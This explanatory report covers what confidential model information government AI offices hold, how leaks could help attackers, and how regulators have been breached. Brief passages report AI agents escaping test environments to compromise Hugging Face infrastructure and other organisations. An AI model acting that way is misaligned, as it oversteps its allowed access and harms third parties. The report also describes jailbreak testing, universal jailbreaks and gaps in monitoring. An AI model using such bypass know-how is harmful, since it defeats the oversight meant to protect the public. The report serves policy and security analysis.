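# Leaks of confidential AI model information from regulators, and the security of government AI offices

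## What do government AI offices know about models that the public does not?

A government AI office is a public body that receives confidential information about AI models to supervise or test them. The first such offices date from late 2023. The companies that develop the models, which EU law calls providers, send the offices safety reports, accounts of accidents and descriptions of their own security. Some also give government testers access to their models. Most of this information never reaches the public. A leak could expose a provider's secrets to competitors, and some of the material might help people misuse models already in wide use. The possible harm depends on what an office holds, which varies considerably between offices.

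A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model, so most of the leading companies keep theirs secret and sell access through an app or a programming interface. Others let anyone download the weights. Both kinds of model count as released, because customers or the public can use them.

Providers use safeguards to stop released models from helping with harmful tasks. They train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts for signs of misuse. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent, such as a dangerous question presented as part of a fictional story. Someone who has the model's weights seldom needs a jailbreak, because they can usually train the refusals away and have no filters or monitoring to get past.

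The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, puts extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These models can perform many different tasks and are capable enough to do harm on a large scale. The Act puts any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in this category unless its provider can show otherwise. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the main examples of such harm are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

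A leak is any unauthorised or mistaken release of confidential information, whether through hacking, an insider or an error such as attaching the wrong file to a reply. Lawful publication is not a leak, whether a company publishes its own test results or an office releases a document after deciding, under the rules that bind it, that the public may see it.

### The offices

The European AI Office (the EU AI Office), part of the European Commission, has the fullest legal powers. It enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models, and companies must answer its requests. Before the office's enforcement powers began, Agence Europe reported that it had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety. A Scientific Panel of 60 outside experts advises the office. According to the European Commission, most of them work at universities, and each has signed a declaration of confidentiality.

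The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. No federal statute requires companies to give it information about their models, so it relies on voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these in August 2024, giving CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, access to major models before and after release. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the science and technology ministry, also depends on companies' consent.

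Offices that depend on companies' consent can still see a lot. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that it had given the British institute non-public prototypes of safeguards and versions of its models with certain guardrails removed. No law required OpenAI to share this material, which is more sensitive than most of what the EU's written reports contain.

Two American states have passed laws that require AI developers to report to them. Under California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the largest must also send it summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in models used only inside the company. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers to report incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's financial regulator.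 Both states will hold short reports on incidents and risks, a much narrower range of documents than the EU's.

### What the EU AI Office receives

The EU's AI Act sets providers' duties, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, explains how providers can show that they meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and those that have not signed have the same duties and must prove compliance some other way. The first thing the office learns is that a model exists, because a provider must notify the Commission once it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models, according to the same page. This can happen well before any public announcement.

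Every provider of a general-purpose model has to keep model documentation that describes the model's architecture and size, how the company trained it, and the data and computing power it used. Signatories to the Code commit to keeping this documentation up to date (European Commission, 2025, transparency chapter). For models with systemic risk, it also covers evaluation results and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. According to guidance from the European Commission, providers only have to give it to the EU AI Office and national authorities on request, while companies that build products on the model receive documentation suited to that purpose.

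The public is supposed to get a summary of the training content that lists the main data collections, according to *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that by August 2026 many providers had published only a sketchy summary or none at all.

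A provider of a systemic-risk model also writes a safety framework, its standing plan for judging and reducing risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires the framework to cover the points in development at which the company runs extra tests, the levels of risk it will accept, the protections it would add at each level and the division of responsibility inside the company. The framework must also contain estimates of when the provider expects to have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its existing models has reached, which would be valuable information to a competitor.

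A signatory must confirm its framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and give the EU AI Office unredacted access within five business days of confirming it, so the office should have it about a week before release at the latest. Several leading companies publish their frameworks anyway, and the public and confidential versions probably differ less than those of any other document.

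The gap between what the office knows and what the public knows is much wider for the Model Report, which covers one particular model. Signatories submit it before placing the model on the market, according to an analysis of the Code by ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI. The report describes the model, the provider's reasons for thinking its risks acceptable, the safeguards and their limitations, and the security measures that protect the weights. It also gives the results of the provider's evaluations, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the office can judge the results for itself. If an evaluation tested help with a pathogen, the samples are questions about the pathogen and the model's answers.

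The public usually sees a system card instead, a document that many companies publish with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. The Code also provides for published summaries of the framework and the Model Report where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. Providers may cut anything that would weaken their safeguards or security or reveal commercial secrets. The passages left out of the public summary are therefore largely those that the company thought harmful to publish. Some may not be dangerous, since a company has its own reasons to cut an embarrassing result, but any dangerous information in the full report will be concentrated in these passages.

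After a model's release, the main document is the serious incident report, in which the provider describes grave harm or a grave security failure linked to the model. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, the report covers the timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's part in them, the root cause and the corrections made. The provider must file a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. The limit is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights. The provider must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The duty covers the model's entire life and not only its time on the market, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*,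 a guide by the law firm act legal.

Incident reports have no public version, so outsiders depend on what the company chooses to post or what other people find. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Lawfare's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* recounts that OpenAI told both the public and the EU AI Office. In September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Henning, in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, that the office knew of the episode but had no formal report on it. OpenAI said that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit a security flaw. The Act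 does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, so the missing report may reflect a narrow reading of the law rather than a plain breach of it. Either way, the office's files may not be a complete record of what has gone wrong.

The office has two other ways to get information when it wants more than the standard documents. One is to send a provider a request for information, on subjects ranging from training data to building security. Providers must reply. According to Euractiv, a company that ignores a request receives a second one and may then be fined. The public learns at most which subjects the questions covered.

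The office can also demand access to the model. Under Article 92 of the Act, the Commission may evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to evaluate it, if the information it has gathered is insufficient or if it needs to investigate systemic risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the detailed rules, in force since 10 August 2026, on the technical means of access and the choice of experts. Access can be through a programming interface or include source code, but whether it should ever include the weights is disputed. Unlike the other channels, an evaluation produces new secrets, such as a tester's record of a working jailbreak that the provider may not know about.

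Some information comes from sources other than the provider. The EU AI Office runs a whistleblower tool for people who work with providers and a reporting channel for companies that build on providers' models. The European Commission promises to treat these reports as confidential.

### Four kinds of sensitive content

It helps to sort the contents of these files into four kinds, because the label "confidential information" hides the differences that matter most after a leak.

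Trade secrets are facts that are valuable because competitors don't have them, such as a model's architecture, training recipe or choice of data, or the date of the next model. Weaknesses in safeguards include jailbreaks that still work, topics on which the filters fail, and misuse that the monitoring tends to miss. Dangerous-capability tests measure what the model can do in fields such as biology or hacking, often with its safeguards switched off. The results range from a single score to a full transcript of the model carrying out the task. Details of the provider's security cover how it protects its weights from theft and keeps a model under test from reaching the outside world.

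| Document | Trade secrets | Weaknesses in safeguards | Dangerous-capability results | Provider's own security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model documentation | Architecture, training method, data, computing power | Adversarial testing, for systemic-risk models | Evaluation results, for systemic-risk models | Little |
| Safety framework | Forecasts of future models | Protections planned for each risk level | Little | High-level plans |
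| Model Report | Outline of design and training | Limits of the safeguards | Results, with sample outputs | Security measures in place |
| Serious incident report | Little | Safeguards that failed | Sometimes, if the model caused the harm | Security that failed, with the root cause |
| Answers to requests | Training data | Monitoring of use | What outside evaluators may test | Digital and physical protection, containment |
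| Access for evaluation | Source code, if the office gets it | Jailbreaks that testers find | The testers' own results | Little |

The table shows where each kind of information can appear, not how much detail the office gets. Much of what the Code calls for is "high-level" description, and a sentence saying that a filter performs poorly on long conversations is much less useful to an attacker than instructions for bypassing the filter. But Samwald and colleagues also specify that the detail in documentation and reporting should be proportionate to the risk, so the fullest files will tend to concern the most dangerous models.

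### How much now flows

Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, a year before the EU AI Office could enforce them. During that year the office collected information on advanced models through what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, which the Commission still describes as its first tool of choice. Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand information and access, require providers to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also have a model withdrawn from the market.

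The European Commission sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Accounts of the questions differ. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) cites a Commission spokesman as saying that they concerned safety, security and how companies train their models. Euractiv, which had interviewed technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen, reported that the requests dealt with copyright and that some makers of the most advanced models had received separate questions about security.

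Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions, which might reconcile the two accounts. If that is right, most of the thirty-odd answers contain trade secrets about training data, and only a handful contain anything about safeguards or security.

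Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how laboratories protect their models, digitally and physically, against theft by people or by AI. It was also asking how much access outside evaluators get and how companies monitor the use of a model after its release. Frank answers would be sensitive because they would describe a provider's own security and what its monitoring can and cannot catch.

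In October, Virkkunen named two recipients in an interview. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), which draws on agency copy, reports her saying that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that several Chinese firms had also received binding requests. The demand was a response to the Hugging Face breach and a similar episode in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that the EU AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests.

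The Commission asked more questions in November, which *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. An honest answer to that last question would list the model behaviours that the provider cannot observe.

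All of this information comes from the providers themselves. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups and several researchers object that the most demanding duties rest on self-declaration, and call on the EU to build the capacity to check what providers declare. If the Commission follows that advice, the office will hold more information, and more of it will be raw test results rather than company summaries.

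By early December, the Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to The Next Web's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), which followed a Bloomberg report. Lawyers doubt that the Act covers incidents during testing, because it exempts research. Bloomberg attributed the news of the planned investigations to "people familiar with the matter". If nobody had authorised them to talk, that was itself a leak, but it revealed the Commission's intentions and not the contents of the companies' replies.

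## What could someone do with a leaked file?

Most of the information in an AI office's files would be worth more to a rival company than to a criminal. A description of a model's training data helps nobody get past the model's safeguards. Probably only a small share of the material could help with misuse. The harm it could do depends on who gets it and whether the provider can still respond.

### Trade secrets

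Trade secrets are most useful to rival developers and to governments that want their own companies to catch up. A competitor that learned how a provider chose its training data could skip experiments that took the provider months. Leaked trade secrets don't change what anyone can do with the released model, so the provider bears the loss.

Training secrets lose value quickly because rivals tend to work out the same methods themselves. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarizes two years of testing, put the gap between the best closed and open models at four to eight months in 2025. At that pace, a stolen training recipe would lose most of its value within a year. A leaked release date is useful only until the model is released.

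Some safeguards protect trade secrets too. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, the filters on Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, look for signs of distillation as well as for dangerous requests. Distillation means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. A rival that knew what the filters look for could collect outputs without setting them off.

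An office also keeps many companies' secrets in one place. Someone who copied the replies to the EU AI Office's August requests could compare the secrets of about thirty companies. Even a register designed to collect as little as possible would hold sensitive details. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed such a government register for advanced models, and it would still include an outline of each model's architecture, its test results and the security standards that protect its key components. The paper said the register should be "pragmatically confidential and secure".

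### Weaknesses in safeguards

Criminals, terrorist groups and state hackers would like to know where a model's safeguards fail, and some are already trying to find out. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, repeats Anthropic's account that a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercial model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets.

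Someone with a working jailbreak and an ordinary account can get help that the model should refuse. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak. Minor ones unlock requests that the filters block only as a precaution, narrow harmful ones unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviours. UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. The answers it got this way were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

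A leak can make an existing jailbreak more serious. Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It adds up four scores, for how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker can get hold of it. A technique that a trusted tester keeps confidential scores zero on the last measure, and a leak to the public could raise that to the maximum. But the scale rates a jailbreak as merely informational if it gives attackers nothing new, however many people know about it.

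An evaluator's notes could contain the exact prompt that jailbroke the model. A description of what the provider's monitoring misses would help someone who already has a jailbreak keep using it without losing their account. That description may also stay useful longer than the prompt, since a provider can often block a single technique with a new filter but may have to rebuild its monitoring to fix a general blind spot.

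### Dangerous-capability results

UK AISI publishes its test scores for whole fields but withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. A criminal or a foreign intelligence service would mainly learn from a leaked score which model is worth trying. A leaked transcript could contain the harmful answer itself, which a reader could use without a jailbreak or access to the model.

UK AISI has some evidence of how much such answers might help. It asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory plan for recovering a virus. Those who used advanced models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan compared with those who had only the internet. This result concerns written plans, and someone with a stolen transcript would still need materials, a laboratory and practical skill. Current models are also good at answering questions when an experiment goes wrong,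 which a transcript can't do.

Transcripts about biology or chemistry would stay useful for years, because no provider can change the facts about a pathogen. Transcripts about hacking go out of date faster, because software makers fix the flaws that the transcripts describe. In the EU's files, such material would most likely be in the sample answers that the Code of Practice requires with each evaluation.

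Developers might want the test questions. UK AISI developed its own question sets in biology and chemistry, with more than 280 questions in each. If a set leaked, a developer could train a model on it, either deliberately or because the text had spread across the internet. The model's later scores would then overstate its ability in the subject, and the office would need a new test.

### The provider's own security

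Details of a provider's defences would appeal most to states, which have the money and patience for a long operation to steal the model's weights. Such details could show an intruder which routes into the company's systems get the least attention. A description of a building or an internal network can stay accurate for years. The cause of a past break-in is less useful once the company has fixed it, although the habits that led to it may produce another flaw.

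Offices that test models may also hold logins for them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes UK AISI's testing of some models with fewer safeguards. A thief who got the login for one of those models wouldn't need a jailbreak. The provider could cancel the login quickly, but only after learning of the theft.

### Closed models, downloadable models and stolen weights

A provider that runs a model on its own computers can fix a weakness for every customer at once. In July 2025, US testers at CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. They found two flaws that could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the systems the agent was using, and built an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. For its later model GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it routinely reproduces each reported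 jailbreak, counters it and tests again.

Repairs can take longer than that, and it can be hard to tell whether they have worked. Anthropic restructured its safeguards because of one universal jailbreak that government testers found, according to the company's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after UK AISI broke them in 2026, but The Decoder reports that the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

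A provider can't fix copies of a model that people have already downloaded. A leaked jailbreak would work on those copies indefinitely but add little, because, as UK AISI points out, users can easily remove the safeguards anyway. A leaked capability test could do more harm by revealing that a model anyone can download is good at something dangerous, when the model can't be recalled.

Stolen weights from a closed model would be worse still. The thief would have one of the most capable models available, without any of the safeguards the provider operates. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted cybersecurity partners. Anyone who stole the weights of Fable 5 would therefore have the abilities that Anthropic reserves for those partners, if they could afford the hardware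 to run it. An office that never receives the weights can't leak them, but it could leak a description of the security that protects them.

### How much does inside knowledge help?

In May 2025 UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the testers details of the safeguards' design, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also disabled the system that bans accounts. The testers attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers attacked again. The two teams met about once a week, and UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI writes that malicious users would have found some of the failures much harder to discover without this access and expertise.

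Anthropic gave CAISI and UK AISI similar help in testing its filters. It gave them the architecture of the safeguards, records of known vulnerabilities, detailed content rules and direct access to the filters' scores. Anthropic reports that this let the testers concentrate on promising areas "rather than searching blindly for weaknesses". UK AISI agrees that its tests benefited from non-public tools and details of the safeguards.

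These accounts show that inside knowledge helps, but not how much. Neither describes an equally skilled team attempting the same task without that knowledge, and all the organisations involved had reason to speak well of the partnership. Some of the help was also real-time feedback, such as scores on the latest attempt, which an attacker couldn't get from a stolen document describing a safeguard's design.

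Figures from UK AISI give a rough sense of how much time a known weakness can save an attacker. Its experts attacked two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests related to biological misuse. The first attack took only 10 minutes because a publicly known weakness still worked. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, because the experts had to develop a new universal jailbreak. The two systems had different safeguards, so knowing a weakness in advance may not explain the whole difference. Still, the figures suggest that a person with a working jailbreak can do in minutes what takes an expert without one most of a working day.

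Experts can still jailbreak newer models quickly. In 2026, UK AISI researchers developed a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests to GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder. A state agency with a good team could presumably do the same within days, so a leaked jailbreak would save it little time. UK AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its own experts, so the least skilled attackers have the most to gain from a leak.

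A leaked jailbreak would also reduce an attacker's risk of detection. By the end of UK AISI's work with OpenAI, anyone developing a universal attack would set off many warnings, and a real attacker would probably lose their account before finishing. Someone who started with a finished jailbreak could skip development and avoid those warnings, which may matter more than the hours saved.

### The export controls of June 2026

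A dispute in June 2026, which did not begin with a leak from an AI office, shows how much weight a government may give to a single weakness. Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government learned of their report.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, and acknowledged at the launch that people could misuse Fable 5's abilities in areas such as cybersecurity if it had no safeguards. Public claims of a jailbreak followed within days. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic responded to one researcher by saying that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and the others contained only general information that was already public.

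On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter under US export-control law, ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter cited national security, according to RUSI. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

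The two sides disagreed about how much the jailbreak mattered. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow technique. In the Amazon report, Fable 5 had identified several software flaws and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It argued that holding every company to this standard would essentially stop new releases.

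Most of this detail comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to play the weakness down. The government may also have had other motives. RUSI describes the order as part of a longer dispute over military use of Anthropic's models, in which the government had designated the company a "supply chain risk".

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after a Commerce Department review of the security concerns. Fable 5 returned the next day.

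If Anthropic's account is right, the technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, yet the company lost nearly three weeks of sales of its best model because of it. A leaked report of a minor weakness could do similar damage if a government acted before anyone had worked out how serious the weakness was. The dispute has also increased the amount of sensitive material the government holds. Anthropic promised to notify US agencies quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response, so the agencies can test those safeguards.

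### How often would a thief find a working jailbreak?

A weakness in a closed model is most useful to a thief between the day the office receives the report and the day the provider fixes the problem. An example with invented numbers shows how much the length of that period matters.

Suppose an office receives 12 reports a year, each describing a weakness that remains unfixed for 30 days after the report arrives, and these periods never overlap. The files then contain an unfixed weakness on 12 × 30 = 360 days of the year, so a thief who copies them on a random day has a 360 in 365 chance of finding one, or about 99 percent. If the office instead receives 4 reports a year and each weakness remains unfixed for 15 days, the chance is 60 in 365, or about 16 percent. A thief who did find one would, on average, be halfway through the 15 days and have about a week left to use it.

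An intruder who stays in the office's systems can wait for the next report. If 4 reports a year arrive at equal intervals, they are about 91 days apart. Suppose each weakness stays live for 15 days after its report arrives. An intruder who stays for 30 days will see a live weakness if one is open at the start or if a new report arrives during the stay. The chance of this is (15 + 30) in 91, or about 49 percent, and it reaches 100 percent for a stay of 77 days.

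| Reports a year | Days each weakness stays open | Chance if the thief copies the files on one day | Chance if the intruder stays 30 days | Chance if the intruder stays 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 30 | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 15 | 16% | 49% | 100% |
| 4 | 1 | 1% | 34% | Almost 100% |

Fast repairs are a good defence against someone who copies the files once. They do little to stop an intruder who stays for months from seeing weaknesses before they are fixed, but they do limit the time the intruder has to use them. Intruders have stayed in government systems that long, and one who stayed for a full year would see every report that year on the day it arrived.

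Actual repair times vary widely. OpenAI fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent in one business day, while the controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, even though Anthropic urgently needed a new filter. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers set their own timetables and don't guarantee that they will act on a report. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, now called SpaceXAI, and received only an automated reply. Some weaknesses may therefore stay open far longer than 30 days. Providers can fix some other problems before the EU AI Office hears of them, because the EU's deadlines for incident reports leave enough time.

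In the example, a weakness is also useless to an attacker once the provider has fixed it, which is too optimistic. Anthropic gave government testers records of known vulnerabilities, which helped them decide where to look. An attacker could likewise use an archive of old reports to learn which kinds of attack a provider tends to miss.

### Should safeguards depend on secrecy?

Cryptographers have long held that a cipher should stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key. By the same reasoning, a safeguard that fails once someone reads about it was already weak, and a leak only exposes a problem the provider should have fixed anyway. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and UK AISI have applied a related idea to AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they think programmes that reward people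 for reporting jailbreaks could strengthen safeguards, much as disclosing flaws has made ordinary software more secure.

Companies also publish a lot about their safeguards. A 2025 Anthropic report described its layers of protection, including real-time filters, later monitoring of conversations and access controls. In 2026 Anthropic added a detailed list of the cyber tasks that Fable 5's filters should and should not block. Some models' safeguards are weak enough that a leak would hardly matter. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe research in which one of them combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four advanced models tested.

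The argument is sound for general descriptions of safeguards. If a provider's protection would fail once people knew it used filters, the provider needs better protection. Publishing a weakness after fixing it can also help other companies with the same problem.

The argument against secrecy is much weaker for a jailbreak that still works. If someone steals the key to a good cipher, its owner can restore its security by changing the key, but an AI filter has no key to change. The filter is a statistical judgement about text, and anyone who has a prompt that gets past it can use that prompt. Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently make its safeguards perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so there will usually be some weakness worth hiding while the provider repairs it.

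Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software tell the manufacturer first and give it time to produce a fix before they publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want much more openness than AI companies now permit, but they consider a powerful jailbreak unsafe to post before it is fixed, and would let companies keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential. A leak gives the AI company no such time, and if nobody notices the leak, the company doesn't even know that the fix has become urgent.

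Disclosure also does little good when there is nothing to repair. A provider that learns of a flaw in its filter can fix it, but publishing a model's correct answer to a dangerous question about a pathogen doesn't help anyone make that answer less useful to an attacker. The large amount of material already published doesn't make such a leak much less harmful, because companies try to remove this kind of detail before they publish.

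## How do regulators lose confidential files, and how often?

AI offices are too new to have much of a track record, so the best evidence about how they might lose files comes from older public bodies that hold companies' secrets. Regulators of medicines, banks and chemical plants have all had intruders in their systems since 2020. The European Commission, which includes the EU AI Office, has had intruders in its systems three times in 2026 alone.

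### How files get out

Hackers who break into EU bodies mostly get in through flaws in internet-facing software, such as firewalls. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions and agencies, counted nine significant incidents among them in 2025 (*Threat Landscape Report 2025*, 2026). Seven began with a software flaw, and in two of those the attackers used a zero-day, a flaw for which the maker has no fix yet. Another incident came through a service provider with access to the victim's internal systems, and CERT-EU could not determine how the ninth began.

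An attacker with stolen credentials, such as a password, a login cookie or the secret key that one program uses to call another, can get in without exploiting a software flaw. Criminals collect passwords and cookies with malware and sell them, or trick staff into handing them over. CERT-EU found that few of the many phishing emails sent in 2025 succeeded, but that more attackers were telephoning staff instead. These intrusions are hard to spot because a valid login makes the attacker look like an employee.

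An office also depends on the security of its suppliers, including its cloud host, its IT contractors and the makers of the software its staff install. In 2025 CERT-EU tracked malicious activity affecting 32 service providers to EU bodies, but only one case led to a significant incident at an EU body. The EU AI Office also has outside experts. If an expert who evaluates a model keeps notes on a university computer, the safety of those notes depends on the university's security.

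Insiders can leak files without hacking anything because they already have access. Some are spies or have a grudge, and others are careless. In 2023 an employee of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sent confidential supervisory files to a personal email account. The inspector general reported in 2025 that the bureau's guidance still did not properly limit who could open such files, and did not cover what should happen to employees responsible for a breach.

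Some insiders talk to journalists, which is how two of the breaches described below became widely known. Bloomberg saw a draft letter about the bank regulator's breach before some banks knew how bad it was, and an EU official told Politico which AI tool hackers had used against the Commission while the Commission's spokesperson would not name it. Neither leak is known to have exposed a company's secrets. A journalist who received a Model Report would probably be more interested in an embarrassing test result than in a jailbreak, and few newspapers would print instructions for an attack. But a copy of the whole document would be on the journalist's computer, where someone could steal it.

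Officials can also leak files by accident, such as by attaching the wrong file to an email or putting a document in a folder that anyone can open. Redaction can fail if someone draws a black box over a paragraph in a digital document but leaves the text underneath, where any reader can copy it. Model-safety files are also hard to redact well because the redactor has to recognise which sentences would help an attacker. A lawyer will know to remove a company's sales figures, but may not see the danger in a passing remark about what the monitoring misses.

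CERT-EU counts cyber incidents, so its figures leave out files that reach a journalist, go to the wrong address or are published with poor redactions. The number of leaks must be higher than the number of hacks, but there is no good way to estimate by how much.

### The European Commission in 2026

Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, counts three cyber incidents that the Commission disclosed during the year. Officials have not linked them.

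The January attack hit the central system that manages staff mobile devices. The Commission detected it on 30 January, cleaned the system within nine hours and announced the incident a week later. Intruders may have seen limited contact details of staff, but the Commission found no compromised devices, according to Insurance Journal's *EU Discloses January Cyberattack That Exposed Some Staff Data* (2026). Martin ties the breach to software from Ivanti, a company whose products manage phones and remote access for large organisations. In 2025, CERT-EU had recorded an unknown attacker exploiting two zero-days in Ivanti's device-management software.

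The March theft was much larger. Hackers had tampered at the source with Trivy, a program the Commission used to scan software for flaws, and the Commission received the altered version through a normal software update. On 19 March, it gave the attackers a secret key to one of the Commission's Amazon cloud accounts, according to CERT-EU (2026). They used the key to look for more secrets, then attached a new key to an existing user to be harder to notice.

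The Commission's monitoring centre received alerts about unusual traffic on 24 March, five days after the attackers got the key. The next day the Commission shut the attackers out and informed CERT-EU, as the EU institutions' cybersecurity regulation requires. It announced the breach on 27 March, and on 28 March the extortion group ShinyHunters published the stolen data on its leak site.

The published files came to 91.7 gigabytes compressed and about 340 gigabytes uncompressed. They related to websites of up to 71 clients of the Commission's hosting service, 42 inside the Commission and at least 29 other EU bodies. CERT-EU found names, usernames and email addresses, along with 51,992 files connected with outgoing email. Most of these were automatic notifications with almost no content, but some were bounced messages, which may quote what a member of the public had written. ShinyHunters also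 claimed to have confidential documents and contracts, but CERT-EU had confirmed only personal data when it published its account and was still working through the databases. The stolen key could also have opened other Commission accounts at Amazon, but CERT-EU found no sign that the attackers had used it for that.

In the third case, the Commission detected an attack on 22 October and confirmed it four days later. The Commission took several applications offline. For several days staff could not use the system for salaries, leave and timesheets, and the medical expenses system was also disrupted, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026). An EU official told Politico that the attackers had used ARTEX, a free program released in July that uses commercial AI models to find and exploit software flaws.

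The Commission confirmed the attack publicly only on 19 November, after Politico had reported it. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that disclosing defensive measures could have weakened them. Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026) quotes him as saying that investigators had found no evidence of "a data breach affecting Commission staff as a whole". This did not rule out a breach affecting some staff or people outside the Commission. Four days later the Commission warned users of EU Academy, a website with courses for people outside the EU institutions, that the attackers had taken personal data. ABC News' *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack* (2026) reports that the data included names and email addresses and that the Commission did not yet know the scale of the leak.

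Both statements can be true, since most EU Academy users are not Commission staff. But an AI company that had given the Commission its security plans would have learned nothing from the first statement about whether those plans were safe.

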